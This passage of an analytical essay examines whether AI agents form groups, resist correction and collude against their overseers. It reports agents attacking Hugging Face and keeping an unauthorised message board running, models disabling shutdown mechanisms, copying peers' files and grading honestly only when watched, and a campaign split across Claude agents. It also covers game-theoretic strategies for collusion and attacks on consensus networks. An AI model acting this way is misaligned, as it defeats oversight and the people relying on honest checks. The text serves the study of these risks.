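- **Selection.** Clean-ups remove groups that are easy to find or quick to give up. The survivors will be more secretive and persistent, which Anderson expects to make them more ambitious.

The Hugging Face case supports the first step of the argument about how groups form, since agents mostly sought help after getting stuck. But they were stuck because their tasks were faulty, and their goal of passing a test was modest. More capable agents will still get stuck on impossible tasks, so if developers keep setting faulty tasks by accident, groups with modest goals will continue to form alongside any ambitious ones.

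Anderson concedes that the evidence on drift is against him, because the group kept to its original aim. PHASEONE[big] appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face after its agents found no link to the software they were supposed to break into, although its record ends soon afterwards. The agents' interests did broaden somewhat. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, but these were still means of passing the test. However, the group's methods had become far more ambitious, and Hugging Face suffered the damage however small the final goal was.

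Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risks easy to reduce at present. He suggests this may be partly because the ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to simulate.

The argument from selection is the best supported, but the evidence supports selection for persistence more than for ambition. The agents on DseWiki survived a moderator's deletions while exchanging help with what appear to have been test questions. A group with a modest goal can outlast a more ambitious one if it keeps better backups. OpenAI's staff had identified the original board on 27 June, contrary to Anderson's claim that OpenAI cleared it without detecting it. The leaders of the incident response did not grasp the board's importance, so it returned partly because of a poor response and partly because the agents persisted.

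### When corrigible agents form an incorrigible group

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, for instance by stopping when its overseer tells it to. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that a group of agents can resist correction even if each agent is corrigible on its own.

A simple example, separate from their work, shows one way this could happen. Suppose a group has 100 agents that each stop as soon as a person tells them to. Every hour, the overseer stops ten agents, and the group recruits one newcomer for every ten members. The ten newcomers replace the ten stopped agents, so the group continues indefinitely although no agent ever disobeys. If the overseer stops 20 an hour, the group disappears within eight hours. A group of 300 would still grow if the overseer stopped 20 an hour, because it would recruit 30. Whether the overseer can correct the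 group depends on the group's size and the overseer's speed, as well as on whether its members obey.

The founder of the message board did something similar. Near the end of its run, it passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], and this let the work continue.

Correction can also fail when no single agent sees the whole task. Anderson describes a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, which split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. An agent that would have refused the full plan could still complete its own piece. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

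Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond's result shows that groups of corrigible agents can resist correction, but not how often they do. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show how often either, because many of the agents were already breaking their instructions before they joined the group. Their result does expose a weakness in testing agents one at a time, because agents that each pass an obedience test may still form a group that nobody can stop.

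## Whether capable AI systems would collude against people

People who can't trust any single AI system might still get honest work from several by having them check one another, an approach *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls "AI checks and balances". This fails if the checkers collude with the systems they check to deceive the people they work for. Researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone could prevent such collusion among superintelligent systems, which would far outperform people at most intellectual tasks.

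### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. He considered "oracles", systems that only answer questions, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults in them. Any of these systems might lie to pursue its own goal, so Drexler treated them all as possible conspirators and asked what would make a conspiracy fail. He assumed that people can control what information each system receives.

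His first list had five conditions that help collusion and five that disrupt it. He later added communication, which made six of each. The table follows *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his restatement of 2025, and includes his reasons for thinking that ordinary engineering tends to supply the disruptive conditions:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why engineers would choose the second |
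|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals produce better answers |
| The plot survives some defections | The plot fails unless everyone joins | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Free communication | Few channels between systems | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
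| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden | A fixed model that starts each problem afresh gives stable results |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Systems lack shared knowledge of them | Training can supply only what each task needs |

Suppose people want a plan to protect a power grid from attack. Several AI systems write plans and several others look for weaknesses. Each critic is rewarded for finding real flaws, has no contact with the system that wrote the plan, and never learns what happened to its last report. A deliberately flawed plan would succeed only if every critic kept quiet about the flaw without having agreed to do so.

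Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion. Anyone who says that collusion is inevitable has to show that every arrangement fails, so a single bad example does not refute him. He agrees with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Drexler's point about the burden of proof is fair, but proving that a safe arrangement exists would not show that companies are likely to build it.

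### Whether engineers build systems this way

Adam Jermyn, replying to Drexler online, thought that copies of a model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. He also doubted that designers could restrict communication between models that work over the internet, or keep knowledge from language models that were all trained on much of the same text.

Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, says designers should count several copies of a system as one source of information and use different systems for different roles. He also thinks some restrictions work on copies. They can't coordinate on anything they learned after training if there is no channel between them, and they can't time their actions together without a shared clock. An auditor can also restart a saved copy many times in slightly different situations to see whether its answers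 change suspiciously.

These measures are plausible, but developers often have reasons not to use them. A company usually has one best model, and running more copies of it is cheaper than training a different one. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that all the copies of ChatGPT are identical, which is closer to one agent in many places than to Drexler's varied services. Companies also want agents that remember earlier work and talk to one another, because these can complete longer tasks. OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, were mostly copies of one model and soon found a way to communicate. A careful designer could still create Drexler's conditions, but ordinary engineering produces them less reliably than he suggested.

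Having more AI systems can also make collusion easier. One commenter compared them to the inner circle of a dictator, who keeps it small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Suppose a takeover needs five willing systems, each is independently willing with a probability of 10%, and nobody reports the plot. The chance of finding at least five is 4% among 20 systems and 98% among 100. Having more systems protects people only if those that refuse to join also report the plot, or if the plot needs every system.

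### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless its builders can control its goals, rejected Drexler's argument in an online discussion. He considered it hubris to think that people could make 20 systems much smarter than themselves betray one another if the systems would all do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy that their designers had missed. For example, each system might simulate a range of minds that the others could have, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return.

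Yudkowsky thinks people would be left out of any bargain because they can't predict the systems well enough to know which would keep it. If people could, they wouldn't need rival systems, because they could negotiate with a single system or build one they knew would cooperate with them.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that some ways of reasoning are simply better than others, so all superintelligent systems would arrive at the same ones. Each could then predict the others by examining its own conclusions. This would allow acausal deals, in which parties that never communicate each do their share because they expect the others to do the same.

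The argument is weakest where it moves from similar reasoning to similar decisions. Two expert poker players may reason exactly alike and still misjudge each other, because neither can see the other's cards. AI systems with different goals and information could likewise reach different decisions by the same method. Drexler makes a related point in a footnote, that a system clever enough to infer that others like itself exist would also infer that there are judges and competitors unlike itself, and would recognise that deceiving people alongside them was risky. Greater intelligence helps a system predict betrayal as well as cooperation.

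Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a formal proof that capable AI systems would collude against people. He accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems would include a traitor, and that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. He doubts that weak systems would be much use, because somebody else could build stronger ones six months later. Drexler replies that systems limited to particular tasks could still be excellent at engineering and at testing defences, so people could use them to secure the world before stronger systems arrived.

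The two therefore disagree about timing as well as collusion. Even if Drexler's arrangement works perfectly, it protects only the projects that use it, and the systems inside it would have to build adequate defences before a less careful project caught up.

### Whether rival systems have anything to gain from a deal

In a two-player constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the two have nothing to gain from cooperating. In the discussion of Drexler's argument, one commenter claimed that AI systems with different long-term goals would be in this position because each would want to reshape the universe in its own way. On this view, any alliance would last only until one system could overpower the other.

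Another commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that this leaves out the possibility that both systems lose. Suppose each wants control for itself, and people can still switch both of them off:

| Outcome | Payoff to system 1 | Payoff to system 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The systems' total payoff varies with the outcome, so the game isn't constant-sum. Suppose full control is worth 1 to a system and being switched off is worth 0. If two systems defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, which is better than being switched off. They may do better by sharing. A system that values half of all resources at 70% of the value of having them all would prefer a guaranteed half to the coin toss.

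The result changes if the systems have exactly opposite goals. Each would then receive 1 if it won, −1 if its rival won and 0 if people switched both off. Tossing a coin to decide the winner would be worth zero on average, the same as being switched off, so they would have no reason to unite against people. Yudkowsky accepted that such systems might betray each other, but he thought current training methods gave far too little control over goals to build them. The first commenter thought it would be easy to train a system on the reverse of another's objective, but reversing the objective may not reverse the goals the system ends up with. For example, a critic rewarded whenever a planner fails might share the planner's goal of not being switched off.

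The first commenter also thought the last row of the table was very unlikely in the long run, because someone would eventually win. In this view, people are a third player, and each system is as likely to side with them as with the other system. This is a better argument than the claim about constant sums, since the table gives people no way to make an offer. Suppose the joint plot has only a 36% chance of success, so it is worth 0.18 to each system. If people could credibly promise system 1 a payoff of 0.2 for exposing system 2, system 1 would accept.

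Offering to reward AI systems that inform on collusion partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that people can't be reliable partners. People would have to verify an informer's evidence, which may be much easier than predicting its behaviour, and convince it that they will deliver the reward. If the evidence is too complicated for them to check, or the systems expect people to lose power soon, the offer won't work.

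People may also start with some allies. The first commenter expected at least a few of 20 systems to be partly aligned, sharing some human goals, and thought that their different faults might cancel out. Suppose one system aimed to keep people alive but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another aimed to keep them alive and increase it. A natural compromise would keep people alive and leave that capacity unchanged. The commenter compared such a coalition with the Allies in the Second World War. Another commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much to win the war in Europe, so the comparison doesn't show that the side friendlier to people tends to be stronger.

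A view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's is that collusion is avoidable in large, carefully designed ensembles but nearly certain in an unrestricted pair as its members become superintelligent. Its proponent gave the example of debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Only one debater can win, so the game itself is constant-sum, but both debaters may care about something outside it.

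The same commenter suggested giving AI systems jobs in which collusion could do little damage. For example, an AI system might suggest where a conventional program should look first in a huge search. The program would check each result itself, so bad suggestions could slow it down but couldn't make it accept a wrong answer. However, some work has results that a conventional program can't check.

### Agents that read each other's code

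A pair of systems may be able to cooperate in a single encounter if each can read the other's code. Suppose systems A and B check each other's work, and each can either report the other's faults or stay silent. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports B** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reporting gives A 5 instead of 3 if B stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if B reports, so A should report in either case, and so should B. Both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would each have got by staying silent, but this is the good outcome for the people who rely on these checks.

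*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a different version, in which each player submits a program to act for it. The program receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) credits Tennenholtz with introducing the idea in 2004.

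The simplest collusive program stays silent if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise reports. If A and B both submit it, they stay silent and receive 3 each. If B submits it and A submits anything else, B reports and A receives at most 1. This makes the promise of silence binding, even though A and B meet only once. But adding a single space to one copy would make the two programs report each other.

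*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes programs that don't need to match. One stays silent with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If A and B both use it, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so it ends after ten runs on average. The last program in the chain stays silent, and every program before it copies that choice. A program that always reported would average 1.4 against this one instead of 3, because it would receive 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise.

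Another type of program stays silent if it can prove that the other program will, and otherwise reports it. Two of these programs will both stay silent, even though each needs proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states roughly that if a system of logic can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs stay silent. A proof of it would make it true, because each program stays silent once it has proof that the other will. Each can therefore find the proof it needs. Yudkowsky and Christiano helped to develop this approach in a 2014 paper that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites, and Critch later extended the theorem to programs with limited computing resources.

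Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, treat companies that can read each other's bylaws like software. They find that some designs cooperate when one would expect them to betray each other. The outcome of even a single game can be hard to predict from reading the two designs, so an overseer may struggle to spot collusion by inspecting each system.

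AI systems don't need to share a design to cooperate. Oesterheld showed that a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate in equilibrium with a program that searches for a proof. Using systems from different developers may therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of collusion.

### What these results require

Each player has to see the program that will actually act. Critch and colleagues state that their results apply when each institution has full visibility into the other's true operating procedures. If A can show B a harmless program and then run a different one, B gains nothing by reading the code.

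Today's language models make it difficult for one agent to predict another's behaviour from its program. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them what it will do in a complicated situation. An agent that meets another over the internet usually can't see the other's numbers or check which model is answering. Running the other program is easier than proving what it will do, but the simulation has to receive the same information as the real agent. Copies of one model come closest to meeting these conditions, because they already run the same program.

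The theory also treats programs as choices made by players who benefit from the result. But people design AI systems, and they have no reason to submit programs that collude against them. Training would have to produce this behaviour by accident, or the systems would have to rewrite themselves. The theory applies more directly to two companies whose agents collude to benefit both companies at their customers' expense.

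Open code makes it possible for A and B to collude in a single encounter, but even under ideal conditions they may still report each other. Mutual reporting is an equilibrium of the original game, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes that such equilibria remain when programs replace players. If both programs always report, neither player gains by changing its program.

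The same transparency could also help people, because AI systems that shared human goals could find one another. Some commenters suggested that systems might show others their goals using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. But nobody can yet express an AI system's goals precisely enough to prove anything about them, so neither people nor AI systems colluding against them can count on this method.

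### How independent the systems are

Much of the dispute depends on whether the systems decide independently. Suppose one report is enough to stop a plot and each of n systems has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot survives with a probability of 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 36% with 20 systems and 0.6% with 100. If the systems are copies that all make the same decision, the plot has a 95% chance of surviving however many there are.

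Most real populations would be somewhere in between. The table adds two such cases. In one, the systems are copies of five independent models. In the other, there is a 50% chance that a shared feature of their training leaves every system unwilling to report. Otherwise, each system independently has a 10% chance of reporting, so the overall chance that any given system reports is still 5%.

| Number of systems | All independent | Copies of five models | Training may affect all of them | All decide alike |
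|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 77% | 56% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 77% | 50% | 95% |

Adding copies of the same five models does not reduce the plot's chance of survival. In the fourth column, more systems lower that chance at first, but it never falls below 50%. Testing one system many times would not reveal the problem, because its average rate of reporting would be the same in every column. Developers would have to measure how often different systems fail together.

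Having many systems also helps less if people ignore isolated warnings. If people act only after three separate reports, a plot among 20 independent systems survives 92% of the time, and one among 100 survives 12% of the time. Drexler's second condition, that one defection should be enough to ruin the plot, therefore depends on how people respond to a report as well as on the systems.

A plot's chance of survival affects whether a system would join it. If joining a successful plot gains G, being caught costs L and staying out is worth nothing, joining pays when the chance of survival s satisfies

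s × G > (1 − s) × L.

The gain has to be at least 1.8 times the loss at a 36% chance of survival, and about 170 times the loss at 0.6%. This supports Drexler's claim that even selfish systems would avoid a plot against many independent critics. But Yudkowsky has in mind systems that could win control of the whole future, and a system that values this enough might accept even a 0.6% chance.

The 5% figure would also change with what each system expects the others to do. A system that expects others to report has more reason to report first and avoid the blame, while one that expects them to stay silent has more reason to join the collusion. The same group could therefore settle into honesty or collusion depending on its members' expectations. Keeping systems from learning about one another may make honesty more likely, but only if each assumes that some of the others would report.

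There is little evidence about how likely capable AI systems are to collude against people. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board in July 2026 alerted a person. If each had independently had a 5% chance of doing so, it would have been practically impossible for none of them to do it. Either the chance was far lower or the agents' decisions were closely linked. However, none of them had the job of checking the others, so the case is weak evidence about critics that are rewarded for finding faults.

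### Models that protected other models

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that gives more direct evidence about AI critics. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese models. Each worked for a fictional company, where it had to assess another model or manage the files that contained it. Doing the task faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this.

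All seven models tested protected the other model at significant rates. Some raised its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its files to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

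The models also protected partners that had been uncooperative, although less strongly. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

This is a problem for Drexler's proposal because it relies on AI critics being willing to report faults. The seven models came from six developers but all showed the same tendency, so choosing critics from several companies might not make their failures independent. The result looks more like a shared bias than a conspiracy. Kahn doesn't describe the protected models as offering anything in return, and a model that protects an uncooperative partner isn't keeping a bargain. Threats of betrayal might therefore do little to stop models from protecting other models.

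The researchers don't know why the models behaved this way. They suggest that the models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data or applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly, but they can't rule out a real motive to preserve other models. They had not tested whether models would also protect a person from losing a job, so it is hard to tell whether the models favour other AI systems or are generally reluctant to take actions that look harmful.

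The shutdown scenario was also invented, although the researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied another model's files when it ran in software that companies use for real agents. Fortune described the study as a working paper in April 2026, and more capable models have appeared since the tests.

The wording of instructions can greatly affect this kind of behaviour. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves if their instructions didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such emphasis. The two findings aren't directly comparable, since Google DeepMind's concerns models protecting themselves and Song's concerns models protecting one another.

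The design of the experiment suggests a partial remedy. The critics learned from documents in their working environment that a low score would lead to a shutdown. Drexler's sixth condition would keep that information from them. A critic might still guess the consequences, and one that has to manage another model's files could hardly avoid knowing them. A critic that only scores answers would have less opportunity to protect another model.

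## Voting, consensus and the cost of taking over a network

A network can restrain a rogue participant by requiring enough members to agree to an action before it takes effect. This works only if honest members can reach agreement while others lie, and if nobody can cheaply obtain most of the votes. Computer scientists have proved how many dishonest members a network can tolerate, but working out what it would cost someone to exceed that limit is mainly a question for economists.

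### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals may be traitors, who can say anything, including different things to different generals. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if he is loyal. The generals stand for computers that keep a common record, but they could equally be AI agents voting on a plan.

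Three generals can't guarantee agreement if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be lying, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander may have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages either way, so the only safe rule is always to obey the commander. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2, so a treacherous commander can make one of them attack and the other retreat.

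With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, and then follows the majority of the three versions:

| Traitor | What the loyal lieutenants have | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, who changes "attack" to "retreat" | Attack, attack, retreat | Lieutenants 1 and 2 attack, as ordered |
| The commander, who sends "attack" to two and "retreat" to one | Attack, attack, retreat | All three lieutenants attack |

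In general, tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 participants. To see why, suppose some method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would let three generals tolerate one traitor. Since three generals can't do that, no such method exists. The bound still applies if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

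Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can show each other both and then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that loyal generals can agree in this way however many traitors there are. In a note on an earlier paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Lamport writes that 2f + 1 participants are enough with signatures. That is also the number at which honest participants outnumber the liars in a vote.

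These results assume that a general can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a slow honest participant looks just like a silent liar. If 33 of 100 participants may be liars, the network can't wait for more than 67 replies, because the other 33 may never come. Up to 33 of the replies it receives may come from liars, which leaves at least 34 honest ones, a bare majority of the 67. The usual limit on the share of liars is therefore one third in networks with unpredictable delays, even when everyone signs their messages.

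### Agents that a liar can persuade

Language models follow a procedure less reliably than the loyal generals, who keep to it whatever the traitors tell them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes research in which a single persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate among AI agents. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group moved towards a false answer.

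A network of ten agents can tolerate up to three liars. If one liar persuades three of the other nine, four agents support the false answer, which is more than the network is guaranteed to tolerate. Designers who count only the agents that start out hostile will therefore overestimate how safe the network is.

Agents are also poor at working out whom to distrust. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, whereas each side wins about half the time when competent people play. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the deceivers will also be better models.

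One remedy is to have every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. A consensus protocol can then make sure that all honest agents count the same set of answers. But committing first gives up the main benefit of debate, that an agent with a good argument can correct the others. The protocol also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solutions guarantee only that everyone uses the same input, which may be meaningless. If 40 of 100 agents run on one flawed model, they can all be wrong together and exceed the limit of 33 faulty agents without any of them being hostile.

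### Sybil attacks

All of these limits depend on knowing how many participants there are. In an open network, one participant can register under many identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this attack its name.

Suppose a rogue participant holds 33 of 100 votes, the most that the network can tolerate. It then registers 60 false identities. It now holds 93 of 160 votes, when the limit for 160 is 53. The number of honest votes is still 67, but the rogue went from just within the limit to an outright majority:

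| False identities added | Votes held | Limit | What the rogue holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 of 100 | 33 | As much as the network tolerates |
| 1 | 34 of 101 | 33 | Enough to break the guarantee |
| 35 | 68 of 135 | 44 | A majority |
| 60 | 93 of 160 | 53 | 58% of the votes |
| 102 | 135 of 202 | 67 | More than two-thirds |

Douceur asked whether participants could detect false identities without a trusted authority to vouch for them. They could set each identity a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth, on the assumption that one machine can't do the work of many. He proved that this has four weaknesses:

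- **Unequal resources.** A participant with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members.
- **Tests at different times.** If identities don't all take the test at once, one machine can take it again and again under new names, without limit.
- **Vouching.** If the network accepts anyone whom 50 existing members vouch for, a group that controls 50 identities can admit as many more as it likes.
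- **Uncoordinated vouching.** If the members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of vouchers. With 1,000 honest members and 50 vouchers needed, it can obtain 20 identities.

In the last case, a network that can tolerate one third of its identities being dishonest can tolerate only one sixtieth of its actual participants being dishonest. The obvious fix is for everyone to test everyone else at the same time, but Douceur considered this unrealistic in a large network.

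Unequal resources are an especially serious problem among AI agents, because a large data centre can run many thousands of them while an ordinary participant runs a few. He also warned that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. A network that treats each internet address as a separate member relies on whoever allocates the addresses, so a change in allocation can destroy the network's security.

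### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood system gives each person at most one credential. Every agent then acts under the credential of the person responsible for it, and the network counts people rather than agents.

Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents per person. This becomes a problem when other agents treat the opinions of one person's 88 agents as independent, though running that many agents isn't an attack in itself and many owners may do so openly.

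Existing identity checks usually depend on government documents, telephone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to extend to a worldwide network. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are ready but that no widely trusted body issues them. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because the issuer can't reach everyone who might rely on them. Short expiry dates would help, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

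Proof of personhood doesn't stop people from lending or selling their credentials. Suppose a network has 10,000 verified members, and some will rent out their votes for $50 each. A buyer needs 3,334 votes to pass the one-third limit, which would cost about $167,000. Without proof of personhood, false identities would be free, but this price still would not deter anyone with much to gain. The issuer is another weak point, since whoever controls it can create voters. Relying on an issuer therefore gives a central authority part of the network's final control.

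### Paying for votes with computing power

Bitcoin weights votes by computing power, so it does not need to identify anyone. Its members, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record and collects a payment. If two versions of the record exist, everyone follows the one that took more work to produce. A miner gains nothing by splitting its computers among many identities, but anyone with more than half of the computing power can rewrite the recent part of the record.

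Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, asks what it takes to make this unprofitable. Let N be the computing power that honest miners supply, c the cost of running one unit of it for a day, and p the total that the network pays miners in a day. New miners join as long as there is profit to be made, so costs rise until they equal payments:

N × c = p.

An outsider who wants a majority has to supply slightly more than N. If the attack takes t days, it costs about N × c × t, which equals p × t. The attack is unprofitable only if this exceeds the prize, V:

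p × t > V.

The network's payments over the length of an attack must therefore exceed what an attacker could gain. The network has to keep making these payments every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Securing it for a year costs many times the prize:

| Prize | Yearly payments if an attack takes a day | Yearly payments if it takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $365 million | $8.8 billion |
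| $100 million | $36.5 billion | $876 billion |
| $10 billion | $3.65 trillion | $87.6 trillion |

According to Budish, Bitcoin has paid its miners about $36 million a day in recent years. By this measure alone, Bitcoin would be safe from a one-day attack only if an attacker stood to gain less than $36 million.

The attacker's true cost may be lower still, because whoever controls the record also collects the payments that would have gone to honest miners. Budish shows that these payments would cover the full cost of the attack if the attacker were as efficient as the honest miners, the puzzles didn't become harder and the currency kept its value, though he calls the absence of any friction unrealistic.

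A bank needs only a few guards because a robber also has to face the police and the threat of prison, and the same police and courts protect thousands of banks. Bitcoin's design has no equivalent of police or courts, so it needs enough guards at all times to defeat the largest possible attack. Budish credits an early version of this criticism to Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, who complained in 2016 that attack and defence cost the same, so the defender has no advantage.

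This condition may be hard to meet for a network that controls powerful AI. A thief can gain only the money within reach, but if taking over the network also gave an attacker control of an advanced AI system that could help them seize more, V might exceed any payment the network could sustain.

### When the attacker loses its capital

An attack is far more expensive if it also destroys the attacker's equipment or tokens. In a proof-of-stake network, validators vote on the shared record in proportion to their stake. Suppose honest validators have locked up $10 billion and could have earned 5% a year on it elsewhere. An attacker that matches their stake for one day gives up about $1.4 million in earnings. If it also loses the stake, the attack costs $10 billion, about 7,300 times as much. Budish calculates that such a loss makes an attack between 1,000 and 10,000 times as expensive. He suggests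 that this could explain why nobody has successfully attacked the largest cryptocurrencies.

An attacker can lose its capital in several ways, each with a drawback. The attack may cause the currency to collapse, but this also ruins honest holders and gives saboteurs a reason to attack. A court may punish the attacker, but the network then depends on the legal system it was supposed to replace. Or the protocol may confiscate only the attacker's deposit, a penalty called slashing. Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018) argue in *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism* that forfeitable stakes make proof of stake safer than proof of work against an attacker that wants to spend the same money twice.

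Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for anything else, so a collapse of the currency would hurt an attacker badly. The processors that run AI models have many uses. A company that diverted them to win votes in a decentralised AI network could return them to its own work the next day, having lost only a day of computing time. AI networks that weight votes by general-purpose computing power would therefore have weaker security unless they also required a deposit.

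### When a network can confiscate a deposit

Confiscation requires proof of who broke the rules. Suppose there are 100 equal validators, and a block becomes final when 67 of them sign it. Two conflicting final blocks would need 134 signatures, so at least 34 validators must have signed both. Anyone who sees both sets of signatures can tell which validators broke the rules.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, examine when a network can use such proof to punish attackers without harming honest participants. The answer depends on how reliable the network is:

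| Honest participants | Message delays | Share at which an attacker can escape targeted punishment |
|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Short | One half |
| Always online | No known limit | One third |
| Always online | Known limit | Two thirds |

The first result comes from a symmetry. Suppose two groups each hold half of the resources, and one group behaves as if it had never heard from the other. Both groups build their own record, because the network has to keep working when members are offline. When the silent group publishes its record, a newcomer can't tell which group was dishonest. Any rule that punished the attackers would also punish the honest group if their roles were reversed.

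If messages can be delayed without limit, a dishonest third of participants can agree to one record with some honest participants and to a conflicting record with the rest. The two honest groups don't notice because they haven't heard from each other. By the time the evidence reaches them, the attackers may have withdrawn and sold their deposits.

If delays have a known limit, the network can prevent this by making everyone wait to withdraw, possibly for weeks. Budish and colleagues design a protocol that, under these conditions, punishes any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. An attacker with two thirds can finalise any record, including one in which it keeps its deposit.

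Many AI agents start and stop with their tasks, so an open population of agents most resembles the first row of the table. A network could instead match the third row by letting only permanent, well-connected validators vote. But few participants can afford to run such a validator, and a small group of validators can collude more easily.

### A pledge that carries no risk

The case for deposits assumes that would-be attackers have to break the rules before they can find out who else will join them. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a way for them to find out first. Validators register their willingness to attack in a smart contract, a program that runs on the network and that nobody can alter. At a deadline, the contract checks whether enough have signed up.

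Suppose the attack needs 67 of 100 equal validators. If 66 register, the contract cancels the plan, and none of them has signed anything that the network can punish. If 67 register, they sign two conflicting records and, until they have withdrawn their deposits, exclude every transaction that would take those deposits. A validator that expects the others to follow this plan does better by joining, however small the gain and however large the deposit.

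The network could offer a reward to informers. To counter this, Chung and Liu-Zhang have each conspirator post an extra deposit, which it forfeits if the network punishes any member of the group. If the deposit is at least as large as the rewards a conspirator could collect, it gains nothing by informing. They also design a version with anonymous registration, so that the network could not tell whom to punish if it banned registering.

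This result is idealised, since it leaves out any fall in the token's value that might follow an attack and any outside enforcement, such as a court or an agreement among honest users to fork the network and continue without the attackers. The coalition has to be larger than one that could only create conflicting records, because it must also control which transactions go through. A plan that works if everyone expects others to join may never start if nobody expects this, because a participant who registers alone gains nothing.

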